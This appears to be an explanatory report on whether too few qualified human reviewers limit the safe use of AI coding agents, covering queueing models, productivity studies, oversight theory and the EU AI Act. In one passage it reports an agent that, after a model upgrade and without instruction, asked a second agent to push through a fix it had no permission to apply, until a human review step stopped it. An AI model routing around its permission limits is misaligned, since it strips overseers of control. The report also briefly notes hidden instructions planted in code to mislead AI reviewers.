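# Does the supply of qualified human reviewers limit the safe deployment of AI agents?

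## How people review the work of AI agents, and the argument that reviewers are too few

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. At some companies, agents now write most of the new software, and they write it faster than people can read it. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person examines the agent's work and can reject or change it before or after it takes effect. If safety depends on review, the number of qualified reviewers may limit how much agent work people can safely use. This concern comes up mostly in software, where agents do the most work and review leaves written records, but it would apply equally to an agent that drafts contracts.

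### From instruction to release

A coding agent, unlike a chatbot, keeps working after its first response. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes the design as a loop around a large language model, the kind of text-generating system that also runs chatbots. The model reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, looks at the results and tries again until it reaches the goal or hits a stopping condition.

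*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a small job in which someone asks for a fix to an export button that has stopped working. An agent given this request might search the code for whatever runs when a user clicks the button, run that part and read the error message. Suppose the fault is a date that one part of the program writes in a format another part cannot read. The agent edits two files and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software still behaves as intended. One test fails, so the agent keeps editing and rerunning the tests until they all pass. This may take a few minutes, and nobody has to watch.

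So far the change exists only in the agent's own copy of the code. To have it merged, or added to the code everyone shares, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review. The pull request contains a diff (a listing of the lines removed and added) and usually a short description. At many companies, software first reruns the tests, scans for known security weaknesses, and often passes the diff to another AI model for comment. Then a person who knows that part of the product reads the diff, perhaps asks why the agent changed the second file, and approves the change, asks for a revision, or rejects it. After the merge, a release puts the new version in front of users, and from then on a mistake can do harm. Engineers watch for problems and can withdraw a bad change, but they cannot always undo what it has already done.

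A reviewer may know less about a change than a compact diff with passing tests suggests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with this situation and lists what the reviewer may be unable to tell: whether a second run would have given the same result, whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, and whether the riskiest decisions are visible at all. In the example, there could easily be no test that presses the export button. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) adds that reviewing an agent's work differs from reviewing a colleague's, because a colleague can explain why she made the change. An agent also generates reasoning as it works, but the usual tools discard it once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose of the change from the code.

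### Approving, reviewing and supervising

Reading a finished pull request is only one way to oversee an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human oversight" to mean any way people monitor, check, intervene in or overrule an automated system. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. The people responsible must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output and override or reverse it, and they must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Most people call all of this "human in the loop", a phrase that covers at least three different jobs.

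One job of a reviewer is to approve an agent's actions as they come up. The agent stops before a step that could cause harm, such as deleting a file or sending a message, and waits for permission. The reviewer can then prevent the harm, but each request shows only a small part of the task, and the requests keep coming. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as approval fatigue, in which users keep clicking "yes" but stop paying attention to what they are allowing.

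A reviewer who checks the finished output makes one larger decision instead of many small ones and can judge the change as a whole. But an agent can delete the wrong files or leak private data during its run, before there is a pull request to review. This is one reason Mitchell and colleagues argue that output review alone cannot catch every serious error.

Supervision is looser. A person oversees one or more running agents, steps in when something looks wrong, and otherwise checks samples of the work. Osmani calls this being "on the loop" instead of in it. One person can cover far more work this way, but most of it goes unread.

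Companies mix these arrangements. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes an incident that shows why. Anthropic had an agent that diagnosed faults in its live systems and could write up a fix but had no permission to apply it. After a model upgrade, the agent used the company's chat system, without being instructed to, to ask a second Claude agent that could write code to push the fix through. Nobody had approved the message between the agents, but a later human review step stopped the change.

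In all three jobs, the person needs the power to stop things. Jarmak distinguishes advisory review, where a reviewer can record an objection but the change goes ahead anyway, from a gate, where an objection prevents the next step. A company can therefore do a lot of advisory review and still have very little control over which changes go ahead.

### Why reading once kept up with writing

Programmers reviewed each other's work long before agents existed. Monperrus traces the formal practice to Michael Fagan's code inspections at IBM in 1976, and says it now serves to find defects, maintain a common style, spread knowledge through the team, and keep everyone aware of changes to the code. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing code.

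That share could stay modest because reading code was faster than writing it. A senior engineer could review a junior colleague's work faster than the junior could produce it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it, which Osmani calls a happy accident. In a short essay, Monperrus estimates that a competent developer writes a few hundred carefully considered lines in a day, while a language model generates that many in seconds. Even before agents, authors often waited more than a day for a response to a pull request, and Jarmak notes that review capacity was already scarce in large organisations.

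The most striking figures on how much code agents write come from Anthropic, which is not a typical employer. In its June report, the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By September Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, and average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the stock-market prospectus as summarised in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). The eightfold and 45-fold increases may not be comparable, because the first describes code merged by a typical engineer and the second an average of "contributions", which Anthropic did not define in the prospectus.

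The growth extends well beyond one company. According to Anthropic's June report, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Commits can come from people or agents, so these figures don't show how much of the growth came from agents. But Anthropic also found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025.

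If a team that spends 10 to 15% of its hours on review started to produce eight times as much code, and everyone still read at the same speed and to the same depth, review would take 80 to 120% of the team's hours. This is a rough estimate, because the percentage comes from large organisations before agents were in use, and Anthropic itself warns that lines of code overstate real gains in output. But even if the team produced only four times as much code, review would still take two to three days of a five-day week.

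### The argument in six steps

Two terms make the claim that a shortage of reviewers limits the safe deployment of AI agents more precise. A qualified reviewer has the skill, knowledge of the specific system, time and authority to find and stop a serious error. Review capacity is the amount of output that the available qualified reviewers can check to a stated standard in a given time.

1. Safe use of an agent's output requires a competent person to check it.
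2. The output grows faster than review capacity.
3. Reviewers cannot stretch to cover more output without missing more of its errors.
4. The stock of competent reviewers will not grow fast enough to close the gap.
5. Nothing else does the job as well.
6. Therefore the supply of competent reviewers limits how much agent work people can safely deploy.

Arguments for the first premise usually begin with the ways agents fail. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's mistakes can be damaging or irreversible, and that developers cannot test for all of them in advance because the appeal of an agent is that nobody has to specify its steps. Osmani's reasons have more to do with responsibility. Osmani argues that someone has to answer for a change when it breaks, and that someone has to judge whether it was worth making, which is separate from whether the code is correct.

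The production figures above support the second premise, as does testimony from people who run into the problem. Anthropic reported in June that human code review had become a new bottleneck inside the company. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, sponsored the survey. The economists Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that review times rose after firms adopted agents.

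The third premise rules out having the same people read more. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced an automated reviewer, repeats customers' accounts that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". A skim still ends in an approval, which looks the same in the records as one that followed an hour of review.

The fourth is about people and time. A reviewer needs experience of building software and of the particular system, and employers can rarely hire people who already have much experience of that system. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of automation may erode the skills overseers rely on, and that newcomers who hand their early work to agents may never acquire them. If so, the number of qualified reviewers could shrink as the need for them grows.

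The fifth premise is that software cannot replace the missing reviewers. One reason is that AI reviewers may share the faults of AI authors. Osmani warns that when one model writes the code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, all three can be confidently wrong in the same place, especially if they come from the same family of models. Another reason is that a model examines the code it is given and rarely detects a requirement that nobody wrote down.

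The conclusion needs all five premises. It applies only to safe deployment, because a company can still merge code that no one has read.

### The case that mandatory review is a passing arrangement

The sharpest critic of this argument, Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, accepts about half of it. He agrees that agents produce work faster than reviewers can check it, and that overloaded reviewers approve work without really checking it. He also writes that the review queue will become the main limit on delivery at companies that keep human approval for everything. But he concludes that these companies should stop requiring it, and gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He calls the pairing of AI authors with mandatory human reviewers "not a stable endpoint", because work still appears to be checked after real checking has stopped.

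So he disputes premises one and five. He argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, with some advantages no person can match. A human reviewer reads a diff, whereas an agent can read the full file, the tests and the history of each function together, then propose a repair and run it, at any hour. He also argues that human review was never as good at finding deep logical errors as its reputation suggests. He therefore proposes that an independent agent check each change, and that a person step in only when the reviewing agent signals uncertainty or the change crosses a set threshold of risk. He concedes that reviewing agents can share blind spots with the agents that wrote the code, and that an attacker might hide instructions in the code to mislead them. He suggests using several different reviewing models and specialised security reviewers to address the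 shared blind spots, but offers no complete defence against hidden instructions.

Osmani's position is milder. He thinks the days when a human read every line of code are over, and he would set the amount of human attention by how much damage a failure could do. A payments system would need a good deal of it, while a hobby project with no users might need almost none. Anthropic already works somewhere between the two positions. Clinton reports that more than half of its code now goes in through an internal agent, but that some entire codebases still require strict human approval and people check a sample of what the automated reviewers approve.

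Even Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. The six-step argument could still hold for that work, and its practical importance depends on what share of all work falls into those categories. In Monperrus's scheme, the reviewing agents also help decide which changes need human review, since a person sees an ordinary change only if an agent flags it.

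## What it means for reviewers to be the binding constraint

The six-step argument concludes that the supply of competent reviewers limits how much agent work people can safely deploy. In a loose sense, so does anything else a company has to pay for. The argument depends on the stronger claim that reviewers are the binding constraint, meaning that adding reviewers would increase the amount of work people can safely deploy, while adding only other inputs would increase it little or not at all. One can test this claim by asking whether one more qualified reviewer would increase that amount more than one more agent would.

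### Scarce inputs and binding ones

Development economists use the same idea to decide what a poor country should fix first. Rodrik argues in *Diagnostics Before Prescription* that a government should look for the most serious constraint, because constraints do not all bind equally. Santos and Hani (2021) apply this to skilled labour in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. In the decades after 1970, schooling grew less in Thailand than in Ghana, yet Thai incomes boomed while Ghanaian incomes stagnated. Something else was probably holding Ghana back, though it could certainly have used more educated workers. Skilled labour binds only when it is scarcer than the inputs it works with, so economists have to examine those inputs too. In the same way, a survey that finds overworked reviewers does not show that reviewers are the binding constraint.

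The answer also depends on what a shortage of reviewers would limit, which could be how much a company ships, how much it ships safely (with serious errors below some stated rate), or the economic value of what it ships. A team that approves everything unread can ship as much as its agents write, so reviewers do not limit its total output, though they may well limit how much of it is safe. A carefully reviewed app that nobody downloads is safe but has no economic value. The six-step argument is about safe output, but most of the available numbers measure total output, because researchers can count releases far more easily than undetected errors.

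Adding a reviewer may not improve the work. Algorithm & Blues' *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Ali Merali at Yale, with more than 500 professionals, in which stronger AI models produced better work until a human reviewer joined the process. Reviewers often edited the strong models' output back towards average. Editing for quality is a different job from stopping a dangerous change, so the result may not carry over to code review. It is still a reason for the test to specify "qualified" reviewers.

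### A queue of changes

A small queueing model shows when reviewers are the binding constraint. Suppose a review team works as a single server, handling one change at a time, with a capacity of μ = 60 changes a day. Changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day, and review times vary, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average time a change spends in the system, including the review itself, is 1/(μ − λ) days.

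If agents submit 48 changes a day, the average delay is 1/12 of an eight-hour day, or 40 minutes. At 57 changes it is 1/3 of a day, or 2 hours and 40 minutes, so 19% more work quadruples the delay. At 66 changes the delay never levels off, because the team can review only 60 a day. The backlog grows by 6 changes a day and reaches 120 after four working weeks.

Suppose the 60 reviews come from six people who do ten each, and an extra agent would submit two more changes a day. At 48 arrivals a day, the extra agent raises output to 50, while a seventh reviewer only shortens a wait that was already short. At 66 arrivals, the extra agent adds two changes a day to the backlog and nothing to output, while the seventh reviewer raises capacity to 70, which lifts output from 60 to 66 and stabilises the average time at a quarter of a day. At 57 arrivals, reviewers are busy 95% of the time and everyone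 complains about the wait, but the shortage does not yet reduce output. The extra agent's changes still get through, although the average time rises to a full day.

This makes long queues hard to interpret. In LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026), Josh King, the technology chief of the AI firm &above, says that his teams went from three or four open pull requests on a project to more than 20, and he describes review as the primary constraint on delivery. He may be right, but a team could see a jump of that size and still be getting through all its work. In the model, the average number of open changes is 4 at 48 arrivals a day and 19 at 57. To tell whether review is the binding constraint, one would need to know whether the number of open pull requests is still growing.

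The simple formula probably underestimates delays on real teams, because review times can vary more than it assumes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which waiting time also grows with the spread of review times. If the standard deviation of review time is twice the average rather than equal to it, the delay at 57 changes a day rises from a third of a day to about four-fifths.

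AI can widen that spread, because an error that escapes review may come back as repair work for the same people. Suppose that doing a task by hand always takes an hour. With AI, checking a draft takes 20 minutes, but one draft in twenty fails later and takes ten hours to repair. Average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 50. But if the team was busy 80% of the time when it worked by hand, the average wait before anyone starts a task rises from 2 hours to about 6½, because each long repair delays the tasks queued behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between faster tasks and slower workflows the "variance wedge". They also show that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if checking plus expected repair takes less human time than doing the task by hand, however quickly it produces drafts.

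All of this assumes that people keep reviewing at the same depth, which they may not do. In the same model, reviewers under pressure rationally check less, which shortens the queue but reduces safety.

### When the agents are the scarce input

Human reviewers are not always the binding constraint. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a workflow with limited numbers of AI workers, AI judges that screen the output, and human reviewers who must approve work before it ships. Rejected work goes back to the AI workers to be redone. Without judges, the reviewers are the bottleneck if they cannot read everything the AI workers produce, so adding a reviewer raises output and adding an AI worker does not. If the reviewers have time to spare, the AI workers are the bottleneck.

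An automated judge that screens agents' changes before human review can increase output when reviewers are scarce, but can reduce it when they are not. Suppose the agents make 100 attempts a day, of which 70 are sound. The judge wrongly rejects 10% of the sound changes and wrongly passes 20% of the faulty ones, so it sends 63 sound changes and 6 faulty ones to the reviewers. If the reviewers can read only 69 changes a day, they would approve about 48 sound changes without the judge and 63 with it, an increase of about 30%. If they can read all 100, they would approve 70 without the judge and 63 with it, a decrease of 10%, because the judge has sent sound work back to be redone.

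In this model, human reviewers never make mistakes, so every change that ships is safe. This simplification is reasonable for studying throughput, but it removes the difference between output and safe output, which is what matters most here.

### The weak-link production function

A queue has a hard limit, so agent work beyond 60 changes a day adds nothing. Economists often use a softer version of this idea, called the weak-link view, in which a scarce input limits output gradually. Output then depends most on whichever necessary task is done least well or is in shortest supply.

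The usual tool is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. With values below 1, the scarce input holds back the result. Let X be agent output, H human effort and Y the final result. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal shares for the two inputs, the function is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. When X = H = 1, Y = 1. If agent output doubles and human effort stays the same, the first term shrinks from ½ to 1/16, the sum falls to 0.5625, and Y rises by 21% to 1.21. If agent output grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and Y approaches 1.26, so increasing agent output alone can raise Y by at most 26%.

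At the starting point, equal small additions to human effort (H) and agent output (X) raise the result by the same amount, so neither input is binding. Once X has doubled, a small addition to H raises the result 16 times as much as an equal addition to X. Reviewers can therefore become the binding constraint because agents become plentiful, even if the number of reviewers doesn't fall.

The equal shares are illustrative. If agent output's share is three-quarters and the elasticity stays at 0.25, the ceiling rises from 26% to 59%. With equal shares, unlimited agent output doubles the result at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiplies it by eight at 0.75. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling. Because the result is so sensitive to the elasticity, it matters where the figure of 0.25 comes from.

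### More code, fewer extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to trace AI's effect from the writing of code to its release. It combines public GitHub records with internal Microsoft data on the use of AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. It compares three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which complete a task on their own and submit a pull request.

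The economists used a matched event study. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request at the same point one year earlier, and followed both for 30 weeks. The one-year gap avoids comparing adopters with people who were quietly using AI themselves. Requiring a pull request helps account for developers' tendency to try new tools when they are already busy. As a check, the economists ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and the packaging tool Docker raised them by 23%, well below the 109% for interactive agents.

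The table gives Demirer and colleagues' estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. The column for autonomous agents counts only the agents' own work, as a percentage of the developer's earlier work.

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
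| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | 30% |

Developers with all three generations of tools made 180% more commits, and their projects had 30% more releases. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because autonomous agents can make commits but cannot publish releases. Without the agents' commits, the increase in commits is about 145%, still much larger than the increase in releases.

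These are averages of individual percentage changes, and less active developers gained the most. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the two together produce only 11% more commits. The figures therefore describe a typical developer's experience better than the growth of software as a whole.

The economists then looked for an increase in four software marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, new Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change. But total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The share of new iPhone apps with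 fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

This evidence concerns economic value, and it suggests that reviewers are not what limits it. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the additional apps may be poor, or that users may have too little attention to find them, but they cannot tell which from their data. If attention is the problem, adding another reviewer would not increase the value of an app that nobody finds. The agent-era apps had also been out for barely a year, so some may still gain users.

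### How much of the gap is review

The data do not show that a shortage of reviewers caused the fall from 180% to 30%. After someone writes code, people still have to test it, fit it together with other work, decide whether customers want it, and choose when to release it. Any of these steps could delay a release even when reviewers have time to spare.

Much of the loss occurs before a pull request reaches a reviewer. With interactive agents, the gain falls from 741% for lines of code to 109% for commits and 65% for pull requests opened. Informal checking by the developer who runs the agent may explain some of this drop, and wordier code probably explains some of it too. Only the fall from 65% to 20% comes after formal review begins, and that stage also includes testing and the decision to release.

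The measure of releases may overstate the drop at even this last step. Demirer and colleagues count how many of a developer's recent projects issued at least one release in a given week. A project counts once whether it issues one release that week or five, and regardless of how many changes each release contains. A team could therefore review and ship all its extra pull requests in larger releases and still look like a bottleneck in these data.

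The estimate of 0.25 is also very weak evidence of how far a shortage of reviewers holds back agents in 2026. The economists fitted it to autocomplete alone, using data on people who adopted the tool in 2022, because autocomplete affects only the writing of code and so gives the cleanest case. They chose two numbers, the elasticity and the weight on the output of the previous stage, to match the pattern of gains from lines of code up to releases. They assumed that both numbers were the same at every stage, and they call the exercise "suggestive". The gain from autocomplete was 11% for pull requests and 10% for releases, so the pattern they matched shows almost no loss across the stages where reviewers work.

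The fitted numbers also don't describe agents very well. Applying the model's formula to all five steps from code to release implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9 to 10%, but interactive agents raised them by 20%. This is probably because agents also help with the work after coding, an explanation Demirer and colleagues also give for gains at the intermediate stages. The ceiling on releases therefore rises as the tools improve. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. The study's records of developers' coding activity end in March 2026, several generations of models ago.

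A sceptical commentary on the Muratbuffalo blog, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), places the study's bottleneck further from review. It recasts the results in terms of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tool speeds up a share P of a job by a factor S, the whole job speeds up by 1/((1 − P) + P/S). The blogger finds that P is about 35% for all three generations of tools, which would cap the total gain in releases at roughly 50%, however fast the agents become. He attributes the other 65% to finding and defining tasks, planning, and meetings. This split is his rough guess, but it fits the data about as well as an explanation based on reviewers does. Mathematically, Amdahl's law is the weak-link function with an elasticity of 0.5, so nearly the same evidence can support a different elasticity and a higher ceiling.

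None of these figures measures safety, and the number of releases would rise, at least for a while, if every reviewer stopped reading. Demirer and colleagues had no record of defects or harm, and could infer quality only from ratings and downloads. Their model also treats AI output as useless until a person has reviewed it, except at stages that AI has fully automated. In practice, a company can merge unread code and users can run it. The study therefore assumes much of the first premise of the six-step argument and is not evidence for it.

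Even where review holds up the work, a shortage of qualified reviewers may not be the reason. Santos and Hani distinguish a country with too few skilled people from one whose skilled people are in the wrong jobs. Similarly, a company could have ten engineers who understand its payments code but assign eight of them to new features. One more reviewer would raise its output, but the company could get one by reassigning an engineer. Demirer's advice partly involves this kind of reassignment. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer recommends making development teams smaller and putting more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software, either by retraining staff or by hiring.

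Review capacity depends on how many people are able to do the work. In their model, Bartolucci and Vivo define capacity as that of the scarce reviewers, who may be a few senior specialists, rather than the headcount of the team. A company with 200 programmers and two people who can tell whether a change to the payments system is dangerous has a capacity of two for those changes.

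## What makes a reviewer qualified

In the company with 200 programmers, 198 have general skill but cannot judge a change to the payments system. The definition above includes skill, system knowledge, time and authority. A reviewer also needs to know what the change should achieve, see evidence of what the agent did, and be free from pressure to approve it. Someone who has most of these can still let a serious error through.

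### An expert in unfamiliar code

Suppose a company's billing program sometimes sends a charge to the bank and gets no reply. An agent writes a fix that resends the charge up to three times and marks it "failed" if the bank still does not reply. The engineers who know the billing code are on holiday, so the company asks an expert programmer from another team to approve the change.

She knows the usual danger is that a second attempt could charge the customer twice, if the bank took the money the first time and only its reply was lost. The standard protection is to send a unique key with each charge, which lets the bank recognise a repeat and ignore it. She checks that the agent reuses the key on every attempt, sees that the tests pass, and approves the change.

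But in this system, "failed" means that the bank has refused the charge and no money has moved. Every night, another program resubmits the failed charges with new keys, so after the agent's change, some customers who have already paid will pay again. That program is in a file the agent never touched, so it does not appear in the diff. Either of the absent engineers would probably have spotted the problem in a minute.

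The expert could have found the nightly program by following the word "failed" through the whole codebase, so a reviewer can make up for some missing knowledge of the system by spending more time, though it can take a lot. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that developers spend 52 to 70% of their time understanding existing code before they change it.

Reading the code cannot reveal a requirement that is not in it. The company may have promised its largest customers never to repeat a charge without asking them, in which case the change breaks a contract even if everyone pays only once. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much such knowledge can matter, although its reviewers were AI models. Each experiment used five short functions, each with one planted bug. On the harder functions, detection ranged from 0 to 100%, depending largely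 on how much specialist knowledge a reviewer needed to see what the code should do. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values, and all five reviews of it objected to something else and declared the code correct. Five functions are a very small sample, but a human reviewer who did not know the right method could easily make the same mistake.

The passing tests may not have covered the dangerous case either. If the agent tested its fix only against a simulated bank that always replies on the second attempt, the tests would never run the line that marks a charge as failed. The expert would have to read the tests, and perhaps the record of the agent's run, to find that out.

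### Conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) gives the most systematic account of what an overseer needs. It starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. A person can do this reliably only if they have causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know the action is needed), self-control (they are able to carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to). In this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

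Sterz and colleagues left competence off the list because it makes a person more likely to meet the conditions but doesn't guarantee it. The billing expert was competent, but she lacked epistemic access to the one fact that mattered.

A reviewer needs real causal power, meaning the ability to change what the agent does. A stop button that does nothing doesn't provide it, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores. Lacking a real choice may also affect how people see their own knowledge. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash that followed, than people who had one.

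Lack of time can undermine epistemic access even for people who know the subject. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists a sample solution and 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Participants also wanted a clearer idea of their job and of how the AI had reached its marks.

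Whether a reviewer has fitting intentions depends mostly on incentives. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must check a hiring system for unfairness but is also responsible for inviting only the strongest candidates. These duties conflict if the fair correction means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. A software reviewer whose bonus depends on the release date has a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from approving the output, and that employers drop targets that reward volume. Accountability can also backfire, because a reviewer who must write a report after every refusal may refuse less often.

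These conditions come from conceptual analysis, so an employer can't use them to determine how much knowledge or time a reviewer needs. Sterz and colleagues deliberately left the amounts open because they depend on the risk.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers and deployers. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The table roughly matches these rules to the parts of qualification and to the conditions of Sterz and colleagues.

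| What a reviewer needs | Condition of effective oversight | Wording in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | Epistemic access | Competence and training (Article 26) |
| Knowledge of the particular system | Epistemic access | None, unless "competence" covers it |
| Knowledge of what the change should achieve | Epistemic access | None, unless "competence" covers it |
| Evidence of what the agent did | Epistemic access | Ability to monitor the system and interpret its output (Article 14) |
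| Time | Epistemic access, sometimes causal power | None, unless "support" covers it |
| Authority to refuse | Causal power | Ability to override or stop the system (Article 14); authority (Article 26) |
| Independence from pressure | Fitting intentions | None |

Article 14 does call for overseers to understand the AI system's capacities and limitations, but the billing expert might understand the agent very well and still not know what "failed" means in her company's code. A regulator could treat that knowledge as part of "necessary competence", though the text doesn't explicitly include it. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the Act contains little about intentions, because it regulates what people do. The Act's closest provision to a rule on independence covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where at least two competent people must normally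 confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a trade article, reports that teams at some companies treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person understands the output.

Neither duty applies yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include ranking job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation delayed them, entering into force on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Annex III rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the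 second date is a year later than planned. The Commission's updated text marks no change to Article 14. Even after these dates, an agent that writes ordinary business software would usually fall outside the high-risk category, so for most code review, employers will still decide what makes a reviewer qualified.

### Many small pools of reviewers

If reviewers have to know the particular system, a company has a separate, small pool of them for each system, and spare time in one pool is of little use to another. Suppose twelve reviewers can each check ten changes a day and agents submit 100. If any reviewer could check any change, the team could check 120 a day and would keep up. But if the reviewers are divided into four groups of three, one for each system, and 45 of the 100 changes concern payments, the payments group can check only 30. Its backlog grows by 15 changes a day while the other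 nine reviewers have time to spare. The company reviews 85 changes a day out of a possible 120, so on average its reviewers are busy only 71% of the time.

Separate pools are slower even when the work is spread evenly. In the simple queueing model above, a single team that can review 120 changes a day and receives 100 takes an average of 24 minutes per change, including the wait. Four teams that can each review 30 and receive 25 take an average of 96 minutes.

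Hiring relieves a shortage like this slowly, because an employer can recruit people with general skill but usually has to teach them its own system. Suppose the payments group receives 35 changes a day, five more than it can check, and the company hires a fourth reviewer who needs six months to learn the code. If teaching takes a fifth of one colleague's time, the group's capacity drops from 30 changes a day to 28, and after those six months (125 working days) the backlog is 875 changes. The new reviewer then raises capacity to 40, and the group needs another 175 working days to catch up, which it does about 14 months after the hire. Some systems take much less than six months to learn. In practice, the group would probably start skimming long before the backlog reached 875.

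Higher pay doesn't quickly add qualified reviewers either, because most outsiders who already know the code are former employees. It can help a company keep the reviewers it has, which matters when there are only two and losing one would halve review capacity. The number of qualified reviewers may also fall without anyone leaving. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worried about losing their own understanding of the codebase.

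The pools overlap, because companies often build on the same widely used software and an outsider can safely approve a change to the colour of a button. System knowledge matters most when a change affects other parts of the program, as in the billing case. The balance between system knowledge and general skill also differs between fields. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts software, where programs can check much of the output, with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess it. A shortage of general skill could therefore matter more in law than in software.

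### Whether agents can widen the pools

The billing expert could have asked an agent what happens to a failed charge. A good agent can search the whole codebase, so it might well have found the nightly program. If agents could reliably explain code this way, any strong programmer in the company could review payments code after an hour of preparation, and the small pools of qualified reviewers would merge into a much larger one.

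There is some evidence that AI can help developers work with unfamiliar tools and code. *Echoes of AI* (2025) found that AI assistance helped developers get started with unfamiliar programming tools. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, asked ten advanced students, all with some industry experience, to change an unfamiliar program of 35,000 lines. Three of the five with access to ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. The groups were tiny, and although the AI sometimes helped participants, it also sometimes got them stuck. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers. One of them has an agent draw a diagram of how data moves through a large pull request, and finds this very helpful for checking that the parts connect properly.

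But being able to change a program is different from understanding it. Qiao and colleagues had 15 graduate students add one feature to an unfamiliar program without AI, then a similar feature with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. With Copilot they worked faster and their code passed more tests, but they did not score significantly better on questions about how the program worked, even though they had by then spent more time with it. A study this small could miss a moderate improvement. The students who understood the program best switched from writing code to inspecting it 4.7 times more often than the others, so how people use the tool may matter more than whether they have it.

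People also tend to trust AI most where they are least able to check it. One developer Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit", he said. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers accepted AI suggestions more readily when a task was either very familiar or very unfamiliar. The task is very unfamiliar to a reviewer from outside the pool, and her understanding of it may come from the same kind of model that wrote the change.

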